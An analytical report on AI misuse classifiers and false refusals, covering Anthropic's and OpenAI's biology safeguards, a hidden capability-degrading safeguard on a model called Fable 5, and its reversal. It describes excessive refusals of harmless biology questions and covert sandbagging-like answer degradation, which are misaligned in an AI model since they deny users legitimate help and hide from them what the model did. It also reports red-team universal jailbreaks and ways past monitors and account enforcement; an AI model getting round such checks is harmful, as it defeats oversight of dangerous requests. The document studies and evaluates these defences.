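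Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) offer some evidence for biology in *BioFirewall*, although they didn't set out to test safeguard classifiers. Their software screens plans for editing genomes. For comparison, they prompted three Claude models to judge 362 harmless protein sequences and 482 that stood in for toxins.

| Model prompted as a judge | Declined to judge harmless sequences | Declined to judge toxin stand-ins |
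|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% (136) | 82.8% (399) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% (24) | 76.3% (368) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus declined almost as many toxin stand-ins as Sonnet but far fewer harmless sequences, so caution alone doesn't explain a high rate of false refusals. Haiku had the opposite problem. It never declined, and it cleared every toxin stand-in.

These rates are hard to apply to ordinary research because a bare request to judge a possible toxin is unusual. The results were also unstable. Opus gave no verdict on 24 of the 362 harmless sequences (7%), but in a separate run on 100 of them it gave no verdict on 18 (18%). Ali and colleagues note that the provider's usage-policy filter had blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier measurement. In the later runs, they counted refusals without identifying their source.

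Small tests can't establish a very low false-refusal rate. When a system refuses none of $n$ independent harmless requests, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

BioFirewall's own screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the upper bound on its false refusal rate at 1.03%. But all 288 plans come from three templates, and 280 of them differ only in the name of one gene. If only the three templates count as independent samples, the bound rises to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. The same problem affects any set of harmless prompts generated from a few patterns. To show that the false refusal rate is below 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 independent harmless requests with no refusals, which is one reason to measure false refusals on live traffic.

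### Separating the classifier's refusals from the model's

A guarded model can refuse a request that the classifier has let through, and a test that only counts refusals does not distinguish these from the classifier's blocks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When their input classifier blocked a prompt, it returned a fixed message and the model never ran, so they could count exact matches to that message as the classifier's blocks and use a language model to find refusals among the remaining answers.

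They placed WildGuard, an openly released text classifier, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each setting.

| What the classifier received | Blocked by the classifier | Refused by the model | Classifier's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The prompt as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request that the attacker had disguised | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

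The last setting can't occur in practice, because a deployed classifier never receives the undisguised request. It can easily occur in a test if the software passes the benchmark's original question to the classifier. In the realistic middle setting, the model's own training produced more than half of the refusals that people would normally credit to the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues measured these shares on harmful prompts, and the shares for harmless ones may be quite different. The counting method works for both, but it can overstate how many false refusals would be prevented by removing the classifier. Suppose the model alone would refuse 6 of 100 harmless prompts, the classifier alone would block 6, and 3 prompts are on both lists. The system refuses 9. A classifier that acts first produces 6 of these refusals, or two-thirds, but removing it would prevent only 3, because the model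 would refuse the other 3 anyway. To measure that reduction, a developer has to run the prompts without the classifier.

Anthropic's chemistry test comes close to measuring how often users have harmless requests refused, whether by Claude or by the classifiers. The total was 7.0%, split almost evenly between the two. The classifiers' share, 3.4%, counts only queries that Claude hadn't already refused. The 0.05% rate for live traffic covers only the safeguard system's flags, so it doesn't include harmless requests that Claude itself declined.

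### Policy, threshold or error

The student who asked how a well-known piece of malware spread could have been refused for any of three reasons. The policy might restrict any explanation of how malware works, in which case the classifier applied it correctly. The policy might allow her question, but the developer might have set the threshold so low that the classifier blocks even mildly suspicious requests. Or the classifier might have wrongly scored the question as highly as a real attack. The table gives an invented example of each, with a threshold of 0.5 and known attacks that all score 0.7 or more.

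| Harmless request | Restricted by the policy? | Score | Cause of the refusal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a secret code for a treasure hunt | Yes | 0.95 | Broad policy | Narrow the rule |
| Homework on acids | No | 0.55 | Cautious threshold | Raise the threshold to 0.6 |
| Graduate question about a reaction | No | 0.80 | Classifier error | Improve the training data or use a larger classifier |

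Some harmless requests are refused because the rule itself covers them. Anthropic's input classifier must flag every attempt to set up a cipher, even in children's games and cryptography classes, as well as any conversation too garbled to understand. A more accurate classifier would refuse these harmless cipher requests more reliably. It is similarly unclear how many of the biology blocks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 come from the rule rather than from classifier errors.

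The homework question is refused because the threshold is 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 would let the question through and still stop every known attack, but the developer may want a margin for attacks nobody has tried yet, one of which might score 0.57. Anthropic says it favoured robustness over usability when it designed the bounty prototype and set its thresholds, so caution explains part of the 44%. For the next version, it changed the training data, the permitted list and the thresholds together, so the fall to 1.74% doesn't show how large that part was.

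Any threshold that allows the graduate question also allows the attacks that score 0.7. Chen's results show that training can reduce this kind of error. Two models with no training on the subject wrongly flagged 85 and 215 of 238 harmless legal questions (35.7% and 90.3%). One question asked whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. The models seem to have flagged it for its alarming words, even though the user was asking what the law says. After training on similar questions, the first model wrongly flagged one question and the second flagged none.

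The gain was narrow. Chen took the training and test questions from the same collection. The first model's accuracy on a general set of safety questions fell from 60.3% to 56.8% after the training, though mixing general examples back in raised it to about 64%. The difference between one error and none is too small to rank the two trained models, since even zero errors in 238 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.3%.

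An outsider often can't tell from refusal rates alone whether a classifier is poor or just has a cautious threshold. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78% of an especially difficult set of harmless OR-Bench prompts, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10%. The rates were 13% and 1% on more ordinary harmless prompts. WildGuard also caught all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 81 for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard could be an equally good classifier with a stricter threshold, or a worse one that reacts to alarming words. A tester would have to vary both thresholds and compare how many harmless requests each classifier blocks when both catch the same share of harmful ones.

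Anthropic suggests improving its own system by generating training examples near the boundary between permitted and restricted content, and by using data that looks more like live traffic. Both changes should reduce classifier error, and a classifier that separates permitted from restricted content more cleanly could also use a higher threshold. Neither change would help when the policy itself restricts a harmless request.

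## The classifiers deployed against biological misuse in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers that screened its inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and use other tools, with a two-level monitor for the same subject. Both companies expected to refuse some harmless biology questions and accepted this because of the harm they feared.

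### A novice who needs many answers

A pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so one successful attack could kill a great many people. The companies also focused on biology because of their own test results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon, and that Opus 4 did clearly better on such tests.

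Anthropic's main concern is a person with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, but no expertise in weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), such a person would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. OpenAI reached a similar timescale by mapping the stages of a hypothetical attack with biosecurity experts. It called a step critical if attackers can't skip it, several types of attacker would face it, and AI would play a central part in completing it.

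The number of answers an attacker needs determines which safeguard failures matter most. Suppose a project needs 30 good answers, and a safeguard lets through a random 10% of dangerous questions. An attacker who rephrases and retries would need about 300 attempts, and the 270 blocked ones would give account reviewers many chances to notice the attacker. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, the attacker would need about 32 attempts and trigger only one or two blocks. Both companies therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic states that its measures don't aim to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts, though they may do so incidentally.

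This reasoning is weakest in assuming that attackers need sustained help. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without AI. It left such cases out of its main analysis because it thinks someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. OpenAI's threat model also includes experts who want to create, modify or use known biological threats. An expert stuck on one step might need only one answer, and making universal jailbreaks rare does less to prevent that.

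### What Anthropic's standard required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard has a security half, which protects the model's weights from theft, and a deployment half, which deals with misuse. For deployment, Anthropic has to show that its safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The policy sets seven criteria:

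- Map the ways an attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
- Build several layers of defence.
- Show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are very unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
- Find and repair breaches promptly.
- Decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range.
- Set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.
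- Document how the protections work when another company hosts the model.

Anthropic wrote and interpreted this standard, and also judged that the company had met it. It couldn't find a sound basis for a numerical target, so it took the standard to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It counted only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with 2023 tools. It rejected stricter readings, such as a duty to guard against every unlikely path, as out of proportion to their benefits. A system can therefore meet the standard with known gaps.

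### What the classifiers covered

The standard concerns four kinds of weapon, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the others. Its constitution divided uses into those it prohibited, those it clearly permitted, and those in between, which could be legitimate but were relevant to the threat. The narrow scope limits false refusals. Anthropic also expects it to lead fewer people to look for jailbreaks, since few users run into the classifiers.

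Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of biology material. It counted an example as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of virology questions | 72.3% |
| Conversations from an internal trial about planning an attack | 100% |
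| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks from the bounty on an earlier classifier system | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures do not indicate failure, because those benchmarks exclude the most dangerous material and a well-aimed classifier should let many of their questions through. The 99.7% comes from only 25 questions and from jailbreak techniques that Anthropic already knew. The new classifiers missed 1.7% of the bounty attacks, compared with 6.9% for the earlier system, but attackers had written those prompts to beat the earlier system.

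Anthropic had no comparable large red-teaming result for the classifiers it was about to release. Its best evidence about human attackers came from the bounty and the February demo, which tested larger classifiers with higher false-positive rates. In the demo, the four people who passed all eight levels needed an average of about 50 hours, and none took less than 33. Anthropic warns that the deployed system might be easier to break. In its later retest of separate input and output classifiers, universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, which suggests the warning was justified.

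### Monitoring, bounties and repair

Anthropic's offline monitors have more time and computing power than the live classifiers, so they can catch attacks that got through and measure how often the live system refuses harmless requests. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

The bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. For an attack that takes 50 hours to develop, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic says it would reconsider these sums if jailbreaks turned out to sell for more elsewhere.

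When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. The company tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, which it split into two halves by date. Training the classifier on variations of attacks from the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

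The repair also raised the classifier's false-positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this. Without that correction, repeated repairs could gradually make the system unusable for biologists. The 20-fold fall in successful attacks was also measured on fairly familiar material, because the attacks used for the repair and those used for the test came from the same red-teaming. Anthropic expects some new attacks to need different defences, which could take weeks or months to build.

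With all these measures in place, Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day weapons project, that would give an attacker at most 9 to 18 days of access. The interruptions should hinder an attacker who needs advice each time an experiment fails, but would be much less of an obstacle to one who could save up questions for a day when a jailbreak worked.

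An attacker might instead buy a private jailbreak, steal the model's weights or break into the account of an exempt customer, but Anthropic considers each of these unlikely. It could exempt organisations from certain classifier actions after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following the usage policy, and it continued to monitor them. Anthropic considers an outage of the output classifiers that lets harmful answers through worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. By contrast, Microsoft's general content filter lets requests through unchecked when it fails.

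### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent divides biological content into three classes. "Biological weaponization" covers help unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would make a real difference to someone working with a self-replicating biological agent, including a vaccine researcher. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse everything in the weaponization class and to avoid detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

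OpenAI placed a two-level monitor around the model. A fast classifier first determines whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which of the three classes the content belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. A question about how yeast makes bread rise might count as biology, but the second level should classify the answer as harmless and release it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. Checking tool calls matters because dangerous material could come from a website as well as from the model.

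OpenAI published error rates for both levels.

| Level | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% |

OpenAI used text that resembled real traffic for the topic classifier and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what the classifier escalates isn't biology. That is tolerable in the first stage of a cascade, where mistakes matter less to users than the monitor's do.

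OpenAI made the monitor's test deliberately hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between the high-risk and low-risk classes. Biology experts labelled every example. Because the test was hard, the monitor probably misses less than 16% of dangerous content in ordinary use. Its precision on the test is even harder to apply to real traffic, because it depends on how many of the test examples were harmful. The published figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples if half the test examples were harmful, or about 15% if a quarter were.

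The monitor is only one of the layers. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-related doctorates, the model itself responded safely 87.9% of the time, leaving 12.1% for the monitor to catch. Multiplying the recall of the monitor's two levels gives about 80%, so roughly 2.4% of these prompts would get through if all the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the monitor. The three figures also come from different test sets.

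OpenAI says a gap in the monitor's coverage meant users could sometimes briefly see prohibited information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in a record of the agent's actions, even when the system later blocked the final answer. OpenAI judged that these glimpses would rarely contain enough detail to cause harm.

### Enforcement against accounts

Biology experts help OpenAI review accounts for biological threats. The company also looks for banned users who return under another name, and may report extreme cases to the police. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through it. Every active red-teamer reached the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. But red-teamers send dangerous requests all day, so they are much easier to notice than an attacker who asks a few careful questions a week.

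GPT-5, released in August 2025, made enforcement harder because outside developers could build their own apps on it, and OpenAI often knows who the developer is but not who is using the app. The GPT-5 system card describes a new field in which developers can identify each end user, so that OpenAI can ban one person without shutting down the app. For flagged users, OpenAI may withhold an answer until the monitor has checked it. OpenAI also screens answers for customers whose contracts forbid it from storing the answers.

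OpenAI had built the monitors for ChatGPT agent and didn't test them again for GPT-5. The error rates in the two system cards therefore come from the same tests, although a new model's answers may be easier or harder for a monitor to judge.

### What outside testers found

Several groups attacked the OpenAI systems before release. They included the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI; Gray Swan, which runs a platform for attacking AI models; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

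| Testers | Product | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with biosafety-related doctorates | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 scored above OpenAI's risk limits |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | OpenAI o3 and early versions of ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| 19 people with biology doctorates | GPT-5 | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with practically useful detail |
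| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours | One possible full bypass, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not given | One jailbreak past every layer |

OpenAI says it patched all seven of UK AISI's attacks on the earlier systems and was patching the one on GPT-5. For each of the 16 high-scoring submissions on ChatGPT agent, it either changed the product or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The same testers flagged 25 cases in which the agent had been too cautious with safe biology.

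UK AISI's success is limited evidence of what ordinary attackers could do, because OpenAI had given the institute its internal biology policy, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the monitors' reasoning. This information lets testers see why an attack failed and adjust it, while an outside attacker usually sees only a refusal. But the results establish that both products had universal jailbreaks before release, which a search without inside information might have missed.

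Much of OpenAI's reassurance about GPT-5 concerns what its monitor for generated answers would have blocked. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the Gray Swan examples, ten from each of six jailbreak types, and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading mistakes. If those 58 are independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. If examples of the same type succeed or fail together, there are only six independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%.

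OpenAI also argues that anyone developing the jailbreak that beat every layer would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. That is plausible for the person who discovers a jailbreak, because discovery takes many failed attempts. Someone who received the finished jailbreak would have far fewer failed attempts, so this protection depends on OpenAI learning of the jailbreak and fixing the system before other people get it.

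FAR.AI was concerned that ChatGPT agent's defences relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might face few other safeguards. FAR.AI still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

### The two approaches compared

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
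| Trigger | A classifier scores content as help with biological weapons | A topic filter finds biology, then a monitor finds weaponization or detailed dual-use help |
| What the system reads | Prompts and answers | User messages, tool calls and answers |
| Action | Blocks the exchange | Blocks or withholds the answer, and may lead to account review and a ban |
| Exemption | Vetted organisations, from certain classifier actions | Planned for vetted customers, with weaponization still blocked |
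| Published detection rates | 98.3% of earlier bounty attacks, 99.7% of known jailbreak variations | 96.0% of biology content, 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test |
| Published false-positive data | 17.9% of GPQA biology questions, or 21.5% after a test repair | Precision of 73.7% for the topic filter and 64.7% for the monitor |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's detection rates don't show which system is safer, because Anthropic tested mostly on attacks it had already studied, while OpenAI filled its monitor's test with past failures and borderline cases. Anthropic's false-positive rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's precision figures.

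OpenAI and Anthropic treat legitimate but risky research differently. OpenAI withholds detailed help with high-risk dual-use biology by default, even when the work might lead to a vaccine. It calls this policy conservative and thinks it is more likely to refuse too often than to leak dangerous detail. Anthropic says it targets a narrow class of harmful information, but the false positives on graduate-level biology suggest that its classifiers also flagged a good deal of legitimate science.

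The Google Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues describe are designed to detect cyber misuse, so they don't add a third set of figures to this comparison.

OpenAI has kept and extended the two-level design. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 uses a fast classifier to find both biological and cyber content, followed by a reasoning model trained to judge safety. OpenAI treated the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models of August 2026 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and gave them the same safeguards as the July versions. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. That claim concerns the model's responses to risky requests in general and doesn't measure how well the biology monitor works.

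### Precaution without a count of attacks prevented

Both companies turned on these protections before they knew whether their models could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The company wanted the protections working before a model clearly required them, and expected to improve them through use. At OpenAI, safety researcher Keren Gu told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, judged that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3.

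This uncertainty makes it hard to say what the classifiers achieved. If Opus 4 couldn't have helped a novice much, its classifiers prevented little harm, and their main benefit in 2025 was practice, at the expense of false refusals. If Opus 4 could have given a novice substantial help, the classifiers might have been well worth the false refusals, despite the flaws described above.

OpenAI tested how much ChatGPT agent helps people with scientific training outside biology. Participants had an hour to answer questions about producing a biological agent, once with search engines and once with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The study was big enough to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. OpenAI cites the result as evidence that novices can't assemble dangerous knowledge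 piece by piece across sessions, but a one-hour quiz is a poor test of a threat that OpenAI expects to take weeks or months.

The participants also used the agent with early safeguards in place. Their results would look much the same whether the safeguards blocked valuable help or the model could provide little. To find out which, OpenAI would have to give another group a version without safeguards, which raises security problems.

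Neither Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 nor OpenAI's two 2025 system cards include a count of real attacks prevented by their classifiers. Anthropic says the risk of AI-assisted weapons is not yet empirically established and can't be quantified from real-world statistics. The number of blocked requests wouldn't measure prevented attacks, since nearly all of those requests could be false positives. Even a correctly blocked request might have come from someone who was only curious, or who would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

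## Fallback to weaker models and exemptions for verified users

The classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered a narrow part of biology and stopped the exchanges they flagged. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic added classifiers that covered most of biology, but a weaker model answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic also planned to give vetted biologists access to Fable 5 with fewer restrictions.

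### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released its successor as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.

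According to the launch announcement, Fable's new classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place and the user saw a notice. App developers could choose a refusal instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The student who asked how a well-known piece of malware spread might have received her explanation from Opus 4.8.

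The older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons stayed in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes them as blocking classifiers that come with all the company's recent frontier models. A request for help with such a weapon should therefore still be refused, while a question that only touches on virology goes to a weaker model.

Anthropic said it covered much more of biology than before because its models had become better at practical scientific work and because it had begun to worry about well-resourced groups as well as novices. It judged that Mythos 5 could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this last judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

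A classifier that looks for weapons content could miss questions from a trained team, which may need only a few answers and can phrase its questions as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, which it considered less able to help such a team. It acknowledged that this was too broad and said it had accepted the overbreadth to release Fable sooner.

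In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Like the refusal rates for live traffic, this figure is an average across users, and the fallback rate among biologists could be far higher.

The evidence on robustness at launch was mostly about cyber misuse. With the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, but nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests. Participants in an outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

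### What users ran into

The day after the launch, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. He reports in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the same question later got a normal answer. La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026) describes complaints on X that harmless tasks, such as checking a blog post that mentioned cybersecurity only in passing, triggered the safeguards. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, had said that the system would err on the side of caution and reroute some legitimate questions.

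pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5's abilities in drug discovery, yet the model rerouted questions about biological and chemical research, which gave scientists a particular reason to be annoyed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the excessive blocking had become a running joke by August. She adds that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, so the switch to another model wasn't always smooth.

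These anecdotes don't give a rate, but Anthropic doesn't dispute the pattern and later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Lee's question about protein is a biology question, so of the three possible causes of a false refusal, a broad policy explains his downgrade better than a classifier error does.

### A restriction that users couldn't see

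Under one safeguard at launch, Fable 5 would answer requests itself, but less effectively, instead of handing them to another model. This applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the software that trains them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, preserved the system card's original wording, which states that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user".

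Anthropic said it could achieve this by altering the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small set of weights. It said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Lee quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Others feared that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation didn't mention the restriction, which was on page 13 of the system card. But few users would look there, and nothing in an answer would show that the restriction had affected it.

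Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days and apologised, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The system card's changelog for 11 June confirms the change to a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* quotes a further promise that programmers using the model through Anthropic's API would receive a reason for each refusal.

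The hidden version would also have made errors harder to correct, because users who don't know that a safeguard fired can't complain about it and will probably blame a poor answer on the model or their own prompt.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. Anthropic's later notice that export controls on Mythos 5 had ended supports that account. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* instead attributes it to Amazon's discovery of a way around the cyber protections. Both could be true if Amazon's finding prompted the directive. Anthropic later restored both models, but at first offered Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

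### The August revision

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work in this order:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the harmless uses of biology in detail, so that the classifier would allow them.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.
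4. It checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful content and dual-use research but allowed more harmless requests.

In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should notice the change most. Doctors and nurses should also get more help with clinical tasks.

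If the tests reflect real use, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic has since decided Fable can answer. But the figure counts fallbacks of every kind, so readers can't tell from it whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Requests flagged | At launch | August, nothing new missed | August, 20 new misses |
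|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or dual-use | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 900 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

The total falls by 85% in both August columns. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on the content it should catch. That is reassuring, but outsiders would need recall figures from before and after the update to judge whether the extra access reduced security.

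Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it gave the figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, gives it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description covers a narrower group of requests, and a professional biologist shouldn't expect anything like an 85% improvement.

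### Anthropic's diagram and the safety margin

Anthropic explains the update with a diagram that arranges biology requests from left to right: clearly benign content, a safety margin, dual-use content, and clearly harmful content. A vertical line marks the classifier's boundary, and Fable hands over everything to the right of it.

The safety margin contains requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier flags as a precaution. If an attacker disguises a dual-use question to look slightly more innocent, the question moves left, toward the harmless requests, and the margin is meant to catch it. At launch, the boundary was so far left that even almost certainly benign requests fell inside the margin. The August update moved the boundary right, narrowing the margin, but stopped short of the dual-use content.

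The diagram simplifies what Anthropic did. It shows a boundary moving along a fixed line, which is what happens when a developer raises the threshold of an unchanged classifier. Anthropic also changed the rules and retrained the classifier, so individual requests could change places on the line. Better sorting lets a developer narrow the margin without letting more disguised attacks through, as with the permitted chemistry in Anthropic's 2025 training data. The diagram has no scale, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better sorting and how much from accepting a smaller margin.

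### Why professional biology stayed blocked

After the update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model. By then, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic argues that harmful and beneficial work in these fields can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and present dangerous tasks as normal research. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

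If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher would send the same question, a classifier can't tell them apart from the question alone, however much it is retrained. A longer conversation might help because it can reveal what the work is for, but a capable attacker would supply convincing context too. The developer has to refuse both, answer both, or find out who is asking.

The argument is weaker for some parts of these fields. Toxicology includes questions about how much household cleaner is dangerous to a toddler, and molecular design includes a good deal of routine drug design. Anthropic expects false positives to continue and says it will keep refining the classifier.

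The block also withholds a useful capability. In a test Anthropic described in September, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, a common first step in developing a drug. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the comparison with typical rates wasn't controlled. But even a much smaller advantage would matter to a drug company that has to use Opus instead.

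### The September changes

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, are again one model with different safeguards. The main change for ordinary users was in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, a task that Opus handled in place of Fable 5, but it still can't develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The table shows which model normally answers each kind of request.

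| Kind of request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after August | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology and everyday health | Mostly Opus | Mostly Fable | Mostly Fable |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Opus | Opus | Opus |
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Opus | Opus | Fable |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | Opus | Opus | Opus |

Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. In the same announcement, it also described the change as 60% fewer false positives and attributed an unspecified part of it to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. That part comes from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

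Customers had pressured Anthropic to make these changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in customers using several models, but Axios also describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers.

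Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same pattern, with one model underneath and stricter safeguards on the public version.

### Access for verified users

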